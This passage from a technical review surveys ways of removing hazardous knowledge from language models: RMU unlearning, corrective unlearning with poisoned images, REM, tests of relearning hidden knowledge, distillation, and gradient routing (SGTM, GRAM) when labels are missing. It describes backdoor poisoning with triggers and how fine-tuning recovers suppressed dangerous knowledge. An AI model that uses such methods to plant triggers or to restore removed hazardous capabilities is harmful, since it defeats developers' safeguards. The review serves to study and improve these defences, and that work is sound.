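3. Run harmless text through both copies and measure how far apart their activations are at the same layer.
4. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce the total loss.

loss = ‖updated(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖updated(retain) − frozen(retain)‖²

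Both terms are averages over tokens, and α sets how strongly the method protects harmless text. Li and colleagues found that later layers process unusually large activations poorly, so the model can no longer make much use of hazardous text.

The loss pushes the model away from activations like those the forget text produces, so it can also affect facts that aren't in the forget set. Li and colleagues intended this, and describe their aim as unlearning a whole distribution of knowledge "given limited samples". On Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the broad MMLU exam fell by only one percentage point.

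This overstates how far the effect spreads, because the biology forget set consisted of the papers that experts had used to write the questions. Better evidence comes from a private dataset on more hazardous biology, where RMU also removed knowledge.

### Why a forget set is always a sample

In unlearning for privacy, a user asks a company to delete certain records, and those records are the whole forget set. A developer who wants to remove a subject from a model has no complete list of records to delete. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes the forget set as an approximation of the target subject. Because expert collections take so much work, it proposes having a language model write the set in the style of a textbook. The resulting set covers what that model includes when it writes about the subject.

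Individual samples can also be incomplete. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) points out that WMDP supplies only fragments of each biology article. People who request unlearning often can't see the pretraining data, so they can't tell what the model memorised. Their request may leave out facts the model memorised or include facts it never learned, which *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls forget-set misalignment.

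### When developers find only part of the bad data

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when developers find only some of the data whose effects they want to remove. They corrupted the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they turned a few pixels white in the corner of 1% of the images and relabelled those images as class zero, so the model learned to predict class zero for images with the white patch. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

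They then gave each unlearning method a random share of the corrupted images, from 10% to 100%, and checked whether the model classified new images from the affected groups correctly. The five methods were:

- retraining from scratch without the identified images
- fine-tuning the existing model on the remaining images
- Bad Teacher, which trains the model to give random answers on the identified images
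- Scrub, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the identified images and towards them on the rest
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified images than to the others.

No method handled both tests well when given 80% or less of the corrupted images. In the poisoning test, retraining did not help below 80%. One dataset had 500 poisoned images, so finding 80% of them left 100, which were enough to teach a new model the trigger. Retraining without the identified images amounts to filtering with 80% recall, and the result fits Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments on language models.

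Fine-tuning and Scrub fail for a related reason, since both use the remaining images to preserve the model's general ability. Only SSD undid the poisoning when given just 10% of the poisoned images, because a few weights stored most of the link between the white patch and class zero. But it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about nine points on one dataset and three on another, and it did not help on the confusion test, where the damage was spread over many weights.

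Goel and colleagues drew the identified images at random from all the corrupted ones. Developers of safety filters can't assume that the hazardous text they identify is a random sample, as the forget sets made up of scientific papers show. The image tests also have a correct answer for the model to recover, whereas hazardous text is usually accurate and the developer wants the model to know less.

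### Why some corruption comes back

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains these results by both the share of corrupted examples discovered and the regularity of the corruption, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, swapped cats and dogs have medium regularity, and a trigger has high regularity.

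Finding most of the corrupted images helps much less when the corruption follows a pattern. If a developer misses some images with a trigger, retraining on them teaches the model to mislabel every image with that trigger, whereas missed images with random wrong labels teach it little beyond those labels.

REM accepts that the missed examples will teach the corruption again and tries to control where the model stores it. It has four steps:

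1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Unlearn the identified examples in the original network with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. This step uses no other data, so it can't bring the corruption back, but it harms general ability.
3. Repair the damage by training on all the data, while continuing to unlearn the identified examples in the original network. Every example passes through the original network and a randomly chosen set of the new neurons, except that all identified examples share one set. Those shared neurons learn the corruption strongly.
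4. Delete the new neurons.

REM is meant to make missed examples use the new neurons for the corruption too, since the original network no longer contains it. In a poisoning test with half the poisoned images identified, the original network gave the attacker's answer on 99% of poisoned images before REM and about 10% after, which is chance with ten classes.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten discovery rates and all three kinds of corruption, with 1,000 corrupted images each time. An answer for a corrupted image counts as correct if it matches the true label.

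| Method | Corrupted images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Scrub | 47.1 | 90.7 |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| NPO alone | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential, but it looks less important on average in their own results. A version that kept unlearning during the repair but left out redirection still reached 77.3% on the corrupted images. Redirection may matter more for triggers than the average suggests.

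Dangerous knowledge probably varies in regularity. The vocabulary and general principles of virology recur in thousands of documents, so a few that the labels missed could restore them. A specific measurement may appear in only a handful of documents, and the model will relearn it only if the labels missed some of those. Li and colleagues ran into the problem of relearning general knowledge when they tried general biology papers as retain data. Related text can teach the model what it has just unlearned, so they used encyclopedia articles instead.

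### When unlearning spreads too little

Unlearning can fail to remove even the same fact when it is worded differently. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that forgetting often doesn't carry over to a task whose answers use tokens absent from the forget set, even when those tokens express the same content.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests unlearning in 174 languages and also compares kinds of English paraphrase. Of two paraphrases of the same question, the winner is the one for which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. After unlearning, questions with a changed modal verb (a word such as "can" or "must") won 67.6% of these comparisons, and questions with a changed word order won 41.7%. The same three kinds of paraphrase ranked highest in all three model families. These win rates are relative, so they don't show how much knowledge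 survived unlearning. Modal-verb questions also won most often before unlearning, at 77.7%, so unlearning doesn't account for all of their advantage.

Related facts can undo unlearning as well. In *UIPE* (2025), researchers trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a set of target facts and a set of related ones. After they unlearned only the targets, the model could still reconstruct them from the related facts. Unlearning both sets worked significantly better and reduced the model's general ability by about as much. But according to the paper, building a complete set of related knowledge for a real model is infeasible because its training data is so large.

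### When it spreads too far

RMU preserved Zephyr's scores on college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered its scores on introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the retain set, because encyclopedia articles don't show where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins.

Several studies have since measured how the damage decreases with distance from the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorted evaluation text into three groups by that distance and compared each model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, before and after unlearning. For every combination of model and method, the damage was greatest in the nearest group and smallest in the farthest. It also depended on the choice of forget set, varying by a factor of 2.15 across 100 forget sets for one 8-billion-parameter model.

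*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern when it measured distance by the model's internal representations. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a version of it for simple models. In linear regression, if a developer unlearns an example by training to raise its loss, the extra error compared with retraining is concentrated on retained examples whose representations point in the same direction.

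Unlearning can miss dangerous text and damage harmless knowledge for the same reason. It affects text that the model represents similarly to the forget set, whether or not that text is dangerous. Suppose the forget set consists of papers on dangerous viruses. In the model's representations, a harmless virology paper may well be closer to them than a hazardous forum post written in slang. Unlearning would then damage the model's knowledge of the harmless paper's content before it affected what the model knows from the post, and stronger unlearning would add to that damage.

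Methods that stop unlearning from spreading to harmless data may therefore also stop it from reaching unlabelled hazardous data. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes training more often on the retain examples nearest the forget set, which should protect harmless virology. But if some of those neighbours are unlabelled hazardous documents, the method will protect them too. *UPCORE* (2025) found that unlearning a more varied forget set does more harm to general ability, and recommends dropping the outliers. In a forget set made mostly of papers, a few forum posts would be outliers, so this method would drop them.

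### Hidden or removed?

A model that stops answering questions may still hold the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They had a model unlearn facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

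The retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, because they don't follow from the others. If the model answers correctly anyway, the information must have stayed in its weights. The researchers compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on forget text while lowering it on retain text) and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had done little harm to other abilities. On the historical dates, accuracy came back even after RMU strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%.

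The recovery rate counts lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. For example, if the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the model would have recovered about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Li and colleagues took two results as evidence that RMU does more than hide information. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations could barely identify the right answers, and an automated jailbreak that broke the original model in under 50 steps still failed after 2,500. But Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy from a model that Li and colleagues had released. Deeb and Roger's test is more demanding because information can stay in the weights without showing up in the activations.

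Retraining on some of the unlearned facts restored others, so the methods seem to suppress the whole group through something the facts share. This could also suppress facts that nobody labelled. In one comparison, RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget text was on the right subject but didn't necessarily contain the tested facts. But the same mechanism lets an attacker who knows a few of the facts recover the rest. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted long fine-tuning because they had never learned most of what the filter removed.

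A low recovery rate in this test doesn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then not reveal the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't easily be split into independent pieces. The results also depend on when the model learned the facts. When the facts were invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, the recovery rate for two of the three methods was below 35%, not far above guessing. Unlearning studies that use invented facts may therefore overstate how robust their methods would be on pretraining knowledge.

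### Distilling an unlearned model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to bring suppression closer to removal. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next token. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its weights still contain the hidden knowledge, but its probabilities reveal little of it, so a student that starts from random weights has little to learn from.

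The student must start from random weights to resist relearning. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly on both languages, but it still relearned Korean quickly when fine-tuned. A randomly initialised student that matched the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

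In practice, developers don't have such an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model, using less than 0.01% of its pretraining data as labelled examples. They then used unlabelled pretraining data to distil the unlearned model into a new student. The student relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned teacher, and with some methods almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

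Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

A larger m destroys more of the hidden knowledge but lengthens the repair. The noise strength, b, mattered less. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering using 60% to 80% of the compute.

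The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO made a 2-billion-parameter Google model harder to retrain on the hazardous subjects but lowered its MMLU score by nearly five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too briefly, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

Distillation does help by limiting what the student can learn from unlabelled data. About half of the bilingual model's pretraining data was Korean, and almost none of that Korean was labelled. In ordinary training, the target is the next word in the document, so each of those documents would have taught the student Korean. In distillation, the target is the teacher's prediction, so the student can learn from an unlabelled document only what the teacher's predictions still convey about it. A model trained on filtered data has no comparable protection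 from the documents the filter missed.

The student's protection is therefore only as broad as the teacher's unlearning. If unlearning on scientific papers doesn't change the teacher's predictions on forum posts, the student will learn from the posts. In an arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with a worse balance between wanted and unwanted skills than another method did, and the student trained from that teacher was also less robust.

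Korean is an easy case because almost any sample of Korean text resembles the rest, and the forget set came from the same collection as the test documents. A harder test would unlearn Korean using only news articles, distil the model, and then measure how well the student predicts Korean forum posts.

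## How can training confine knowledge that nobody labelled?

Unlearning starts with a model that has already mixed dangerous knowledge with everything else it learned. Gradient routing is meant to prevent this mixing by directing what the model learns from labelled text into reserved parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards.

A developer with complete labels could simply delete the dangerous text. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete. In their experiments, knowledge from unlabelled text on the same subject also tended to end up in the reserved parameters, an effect they call absorption.

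### Blocking part of the gradient

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the text goes through the network's layers in order and produces a prediction. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, working back from the loss towards the first layer. The effect of any value v on the loss is the sum of its effects through every later value u that depends on it. Gradient routing multiplies each term in this sum by a weight chosen for the training example:

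routed gradient at v = Σ over u of (weight of the link from v to u) × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient on that link, so the example doesn't update parameters that affect the loss only through that link. The forward pass stays the same, so every part of the network still contributes to the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. One network compressed each image into 32 numbers, and another rebuilt the image from them. Gradients from digits 0 to 4 could pass through only one half of the 32 numbers, and gradients from digits 5 to 9 only through the other half. They then used a separate network to rebuild every digit from that second half alone. Its average error was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 but 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, for which it produced almost the same image every time.

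This clean split required a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. Without it, even when a network was trained only on the digits 5 to 9, the other networks could use the numbers it produced to rebuild the digits 0 to 4. Routing controls which parameters learn from an example, but those parameters may still learn features that help with other examples.

### Removing stories about trees

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model, using 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about 20% of the total.

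1. **Expand:** they added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
2. **Route:** they trained the model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the forget stories, the new neurons learned normally, while a mask reduced or reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. **Ablate:** they deleted the new neurons, then repaired some of the damage by training on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

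The strength of the mask depended on the word. "Tree" appeared only in forget stories, so its gradients in the original neurons had a weight of −0.75. A negative weight trains those neurons to predict the word less well. "The" was common in both kinds of story and kept a weight of 1. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories as in the others, and its weight was between those two.

The negative weights suggest another explanation for the results, but preliminary measurements didn't support it. Under this explanation, the original neurons lower the probability of the routed words and the new neurons raise it again, so deleting the new neurons raises the loss without removing any knowledge. Compared with a model trained only on retain stories, the ablated model did worse on the unrouted words of forget stories but better on the routed ones. In a control model with the same extra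 neurons but no routing, deleting them had almost no effect.

Ablation also damaged ordinary writing. In one sample about a girl named Lily, the model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", apparently leaving out the word "tree".

### Why unlabelled text can end up in the removable part

Absorption depends on features that labelled and unlabelled text share. According to Cloud and colleagues, routing labelled examples creates such features in the reserved parameters. The features also respond to related unlabelled text and improve the model's predictions on it. This leaves less error for the other parameters to correct, so they learn less about the subject.

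A toy case, far simpler than a real network, can illustrate this. Suppose a model can store one fact in a removable weight, a permanent weight or both, and the fact is fully learned when the two weights sum to 1. The error on each example is 1 minus that sum. Every weight the example may update moves by a small fixed fraction of the error. Labelled examples update only the removable weight, and unlabelled examples update both equally.

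Suppose both weights start at 0 and the fraction is one tenth. A labelled example raises the removable weight to 0.1. If the next example is unlabelled, the error is 0.9, so both weights rise by 0.09. The removable weight is now 0.19 and the permanent one 0.09. The permanent weight would have reached 0.1 if the removable weight had not already reduced the error.

If a share q of the examples is labelled and the two kinds are well mixed, the removable weight moves on every example, but the permanent weight moves only on the remaining share, 1 − q. The permanent weight therefore stays at about 1 − q times the removable one. Since they end up adding to 1:

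permanent weight = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The table compares this with filtering out the labelled examples and training a model on the rest long enough for it to learn the fact.

| Share of examples labelled | Fact left after routing and ablation | Fact learned after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1/2 | all |
| 50% | 1/3 | all |
| 80% | 1/6 | all |
| 98% | about 1/50 | all |
| 100% | none | none |

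The last column may understate how well filtering works, because a real model may never learn a fact that appears only a few times in the filtered data. The middle column assumes that unlabelled examples update both weights equally. If they moved the permanent weight only a tenth as fast as the removable one, the permanent share with half the examples labelled would fall from a third to about 5%.

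The order of the examples also matters. If all the labelled examples came first, the removable weight would learn the whole fact and leave no error to change the permanent weight. If they came last, each weight would already hold half of the fact, and the labels would change nothing.

The toy case also assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples contain the same fact. Suppose the labelled examples are virology papers, and an unlabelled forum post describes a laboratory trick that none of the papers mentions. For that trick, q is 0, and half of it would go to the permanent weight. In a real network, features learned from the papers might still help predict the post, and the removable part could then absorb some of the trick. Absorption should therefore work best for missed text that resembles the labelled text.

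Cloud and colleagues found some evidence that routing affects more than the labelled tokens. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "influenza" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model on general web text and then trained it on two of WMDP's forget papers to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss on other forget papers was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation only reduced the increase to 0.171, so most of it came from tokens that had no label.

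Those words came from papers full of routed words, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a document containing none of the 20 tokens. Routing only the place name "California" also brought the names of other states into the same part of the model.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

The original method substantially reduces a model's general ability. Shilov and colleagues think this is partly because the method blocks gradients at the neurons' activations. Earlier layers normally learn from gradients that pass through those neurons, so blocking them also changes what those layers learn.

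The original method leaves gaps too. Each layer's down-projection parameters carry the neurons' outputs back to the rest of the network. Their gradient doesn't pass through the blocked point, so they still learn from forget text. Layers without a mask also learn from it.

Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates the ordinary gradient for every parameter, then discards the gradients for the permanent parameters and leaves those for the removable parameters unchanged. It does this in every layer. In the model trained on English and Spanish stories, the removable part of each layer was 64 of its 2,048 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text.

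The training rule depends on which of three groups a text belongs to.

| Text | Forward pass | Removable parameters | Permanent parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | The whole network runs | Learn | Don't learn |
| Unlabelled data | The whole network runs | Learn | Learn |
| Labelled retain data | Removable parameters are set to zero | Don't learn | Learn |

The rule for retain data trains the model to work without its removable parameters, so deleting them at the end does less damage. The rule for unlabelled data lets the removable parameters contribute to the prediction, which absorption requires.

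A wrong retain label therefore does more harm than a missing label. In the toy case, labelling a forget example as retain switches off the removable weight, so the error depends only on the permanent weight, which keeps growing however much the removable weight has learned. With enough such examples and training, the whole fact would move into the permanent weight. SGTM therefore reserves the retain label for text that the classifier is confident about. It doesn't need many such labels. In an experiment that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues labelled only a tenth of the non-biology articles as retain and left the rest unlabelled.

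The same experiment shows how much the change in masking helped. With the original method, the final losses were about the same as those of a model trained without biology articles at a fifth of the way through its training. SGTM reduced general knowledge by about as much as losing 5% of the training compute would. When the researchers let biology text update the down-projections again, general ability improved, but forgetting weakened by more than the improvement could justify. This supports their view that the gaps in the original method matter.

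### What the gradients show

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether unlabelled text mainly updates the removable parameters. They took a trained SGTM model from the bilingual experiment, with Spanish as forget data, and ran new stories through it without masking anything. For each story, they calculated the relative gradient norm, separately for the removable and permanent parameters:

relative gradient norm = size of the gradient / size of the parameters

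This measure was larger for the removable parameters than for the permanent ones on Spanish stories, and smaller on English stories. The removable parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. The separation between the two languages therefore no longer depended on a mask, which Shilov and colleagues take as confirmation of absorption.

The evidence is weaker for the permanent parameters, which matter more because they remain after ablation. Their gradients were only slightly smaller on Spanish stories than on English ones. Shilov and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with how well ablation removed the model's Spanish, even when some Spanish stories were unlabelled. They suggest that the direction of a gradient matters as well as its size. For example, a Spanish story might strongly adjust features that help with storytelling in any language, without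 adding much knowledge of Spanish to the permanent parameters.

Dividing the gradient norm by the parameter norm also makes the removable part look more important. Each layer has about 31 permanent parameters for every removable one. If individual parameters are similar in size in both groups, the permanent group's norm is about √31, or 5.6, times as large. When the relative gradient norms are equal, the permanent parameters therefore receive a gradient about 5.6 times as large in absolute terms.

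Another limit is that Shilov and colleagues trained this model with perfect labels, so its unlabelled data was all English. The removable parameters had already learned Spanish from the full set of stories when the researchers measured the gradients. The result therefore shows how a new Spanish story would update a model whose removable parameters already specialise in Spanish. Early in training, before they specialise, unlabelled Spanish might update both groups of parameters much more evenly. Measuring the gradients throughout a training run with missing labels would be a better test.

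### One module for each subject

SGTM can produce a useful model without biology, but the full model, before ablation, has less biological knowledge than ordinary training would give it. The Wikipedia model had only as much as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. This is a problem for a developer who wants to give trusted researchers the full model and everyone else a restricted one.

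A looser version of SGTM raised the figure to 70%. It had four times as many removable neurons and let biology text update the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the down-projections. But after ablation, the model kept biological knowledge worth 12% of the compute, compared with 5% for a filtered model.

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce both kinds of model from one training run. Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each dangerous subject:

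layer output = core(input) + Σ m_i × module_i(input)

Each m_i is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core always runs. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each of the four modules had 640. During training, the label decides what runs and what learns:

- On text about a dangerous subject, the core and that subject's module run. The module always learns, and the core learns with a probability that the developer sets, which was 50% in the main experiments.
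- On ordinary text, the core runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.
- On unlabelled text, the core and every module run and learn.

Letting the core learn from labelled dangerous text improves the full model, although it may seem to defeat the purpose. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on short stories sorted by topic, using compute-adjusted loss. A score of 0.69, for instance, means an ordinary model would reach the same loss after 69% of its training.

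| Stories tested | Core never learns from module topics | Core always learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary topics | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics whose module is on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics whose module is off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topics whose module is off, after fine-tuning to restore them | 0.78 | 0.97 |

If the core always learns, an attacker can restore almost all the removed knowledge with a little fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues recommend a probability between 30% and 50%, which keeps most of the benefit for the full model while removing much of the knowledge.

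Switching on random modules for ordinary text addresses a different problem, which is that modules that have never processed ordinary text make the model worse at it. Without this step, the model scored 0.98 on ordinary stories with every module off, but only 0.87 with one on. When a random module was on in about half of the ordinary batches, both scores were around 0.93. When one was on in every batch, the model came to depend on the modules, and its score with them all off fell to 0.79.

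GRAM also needs care when developers add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, as they often do. If those batches have different labels, gradients from ordinary text can end up in a virology module's update and outweigh the gradients it should learn from. Roland and colleagues prevented this by freezing, for each small batch, the modules that shouldn't learn from it. In a model with 200 million parameters, this raised the score on subjects whose module was on from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed the score on removed subjects.

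The rule for unlabelled text follows the same reasoning as SGTM's. If the virology module runs on every unlabelled document, its features can help predict the virology papers among them, which leaves less for the core to learn. But almost all unlabelled text is ordinary, and the modules learn from that too, so they may absorb general knowledge that the model loses when the developer switches them off.

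This may be why Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of an ordinary block when they removed half the labels. GRAM then removed dangerous knowledge better than filtering did. They attribute this to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models.

### Why ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't do this

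GRAM resembles a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which each layer contains many blocks called experts. A small network called a router picks a few experts for each token, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses at once.

The router learns along with the rest of the model, by reducing the loss. The loss doesn't reward it for keeping virology in a single expert, so virology may be spread across several experts that also handle other subjects. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learned routers don't reliably separate subjects. Deleting an expert could therefore damage many harmless abilities and still leave much of the dangerous knowledge in place.

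A developer could replace the learned router with labels. DEMix, an earlier method, does this by giving each subject its own expert and running only that expert on the subject's text. The labels then determine where knowledge goes, but the design rules out absorption because the other experts don't take part in the prediction. In the toy case, an unlabelled example would run only through the permanent weight. What the removable weight had learned couldn't reduce the error, so the permanent weight would learn the whole fact, as it would after filtering.

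DEMix also has no shared core, so each expert must learn basic language from its own subject's text. On Roland and colleagues' short stories, it scored only 0.25 on ordinary topics and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep.

Cloud and colleagues tested a DEMix model on their stories about trees, with one expert for labelled forget stories and another for everything else. If any forget stories were unlabelled, deleting the forget expert made the model better at predicting forget stories. The remaining expert had learned about trees from the unlabelled stories and had trained on far more text than the deleted one.

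## How well does that confinement hold when labels are missing or wrong?

If unlabelled forget data mostly updates the removable parameters, deleting those parameters should remove most of what the model learned from that data. Researchers can test this by hiding some of their labels. In these tests, gradient routing has removed more knowledge than filtering, though the models were small and most of the hidden labels were chosen at random.

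### Hiding the labels of Spanish stories

Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on English children's stories and their Spanish translations, with Spanish as the forget data. They left a random share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, trained a model with SGTM, deleted its removable parameters and measured its loss on new stories in both languages. For comparison, they trained models with the original gradient routing method and with a filter that removed only the labelled Spanish.

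A high loss on Spanish text can exaggerate how much Spanish a model has forgotten. After ablation, a model may give every Spanish word a tiny probability, even if it can still tell which one fits the sentence best. The researchers therefore trained a correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount in every context. They corrected every model this way before comparing losses.

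Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a few Spanish stories got past the filter. Both routing methods declined more slowly. SGTM did better than the original routing method in both languages at every share of missing labels, though filtering preserved English best.

When 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled, the SGTM model's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. But its English was only as good as the filtered model's after about 80% of training. A model that is worse at everything will also be worse at Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues used copies saved during training to compare the two at equal English loss, and SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss.

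### How much leaks into the permanent parameters

To express these losses as an amount of text, the researchers defined leakage:

leakage = forget tokens that ordinary training needs to reach the same forget loss / missed forget tokens

They found the top number by training ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million missed tokens. Its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens:

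965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

A filter has a leakage of 1, because the model trains normally on any text the filter misses. The corpus held 718 million Spanish tokens, so a filter would need 99.87% recall to let only 965,000 through. SGTM reached the same Spanish loss as that filter would, with 80% of the Spanish text labeled.

At this model size, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. If the 2% figure is for the 40% case, doubling the missed text raised the amount learned roughly sixfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 million tokens. In that case, a developer couldn't assume that leakage measured with few labels missing would stay the same with many missing.

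The true leakage may be higher than Shilov and colleagues measured. They did not apply the correction for very low probabilities, so ablation may have inflated the SGTM model's Spanish loss as a side effect. The ordinary models had no parameters deleted, so their losses were not inflated this way.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers take this as a sign that SGTM protects larger models better. They contrast it with filtering, where Souly and colleagues' poisoning results suggest that larger models need ever more accurate classifiers. However, the extra training data may also have contributed to the trend. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so its removable parameters had eight times as many labelled Spanish stories to specialise on. The amount of missed Spanish text also grew eightfold, so unless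 leakage fell by a factor of eight, the largest model still learned more Spanish from missed stories than the smallest did.

### Wrong flags as well as missing ones

A real classifier also flags harmless text. Shilov and colleagues studied both errors together by varying the share of Spanish stories given a forget label and the share of English stories given one by mistake. A filter discards a wrongly flagged English story, while SGTM trains only the removable parameters on it, which the developer later deletes. The final model therefore learns little from the story with either method.

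Filtering matched SGTM at removing Spanish only when the classifier's recall was perfect. SGTM's advantage was greatest when recall was between 40% and 80%. SGTM reduced English performance most when the classifier was nearly perfect, so it would be least useful to a developer with an excellent classifier.

The experiment is weaker evidence about classifiers with low precision. About 60% of the tokens were Spanish, so with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, more than nine tenths of the flagged text would still be Spanish. In the earlier example of a corpus with 1% hazardous documents, the strict filter's precision was about 12%. If a developer used those flags for routing, most of the text assigned to the removable parameters would be harmless, and the parameters might never specialise in the dangerous subject.

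Developers can get round this with routing by giving a forget label only to documents with very high scores and leaving the doubtful ones unlabelled. A filter with the same threshold would let the model learn fully from the doubtful documents, whereas SGTM may confine much of what the model learns from them to the parameters set aside for removal.

In all these runs, every story labelled as retain data was in English. The Spanish tests therefore do not test the effect of wrong retain labels, the error that should damage SGTM the most. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, also warns that such errors can teach the ablated model harmful capabilities.

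### Biology on Wikipedia

To test the effect of natural labeling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Some articles on other subjects, such as medicine, carried a retain label even though they also contained biology.

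They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The table shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, as a percentage of the full training run.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM after ablation |
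|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93 | 33 | 62 |
| General subjects | 110 | 115 | 95 |

SGTM removed the most biology, but the size of its lead over the filters is uncertain. The conversion to compute relies on a trend line through four ordinary models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest, so the 1% figure is an extrapolation. The researchers also acknowledge that both filters removed most of what an ordinary model learns about biology.

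The row for neighbouring subjects is better evidence of absorption. The SGTM model trained on the same medical articles as the weakly filtered model, yet it ended up with less biology knowledge. It also retained far more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model. But it lost much more of that knowledge than the weakly filtered model did, probably because the removable parameters had absorbed some medicine along with the biology, since a medical article can resemble biology without containing anything the developer wants to remove.

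On general subjects, SGTM had the 5% compute penalty mentioned earlier, while the filtered models did better than the ordinarily trained one because the time saved went to training on more general text. That gain would be smaller in practice, since hazardous documents probably make up a much smaller share of real training data than biology articles do of Wikipedia.

As described earlier, the full model also learns little biology under standard SGTM. The looser version eases this problem and, before ablation, nearly matched ordinary training on all other subjects.

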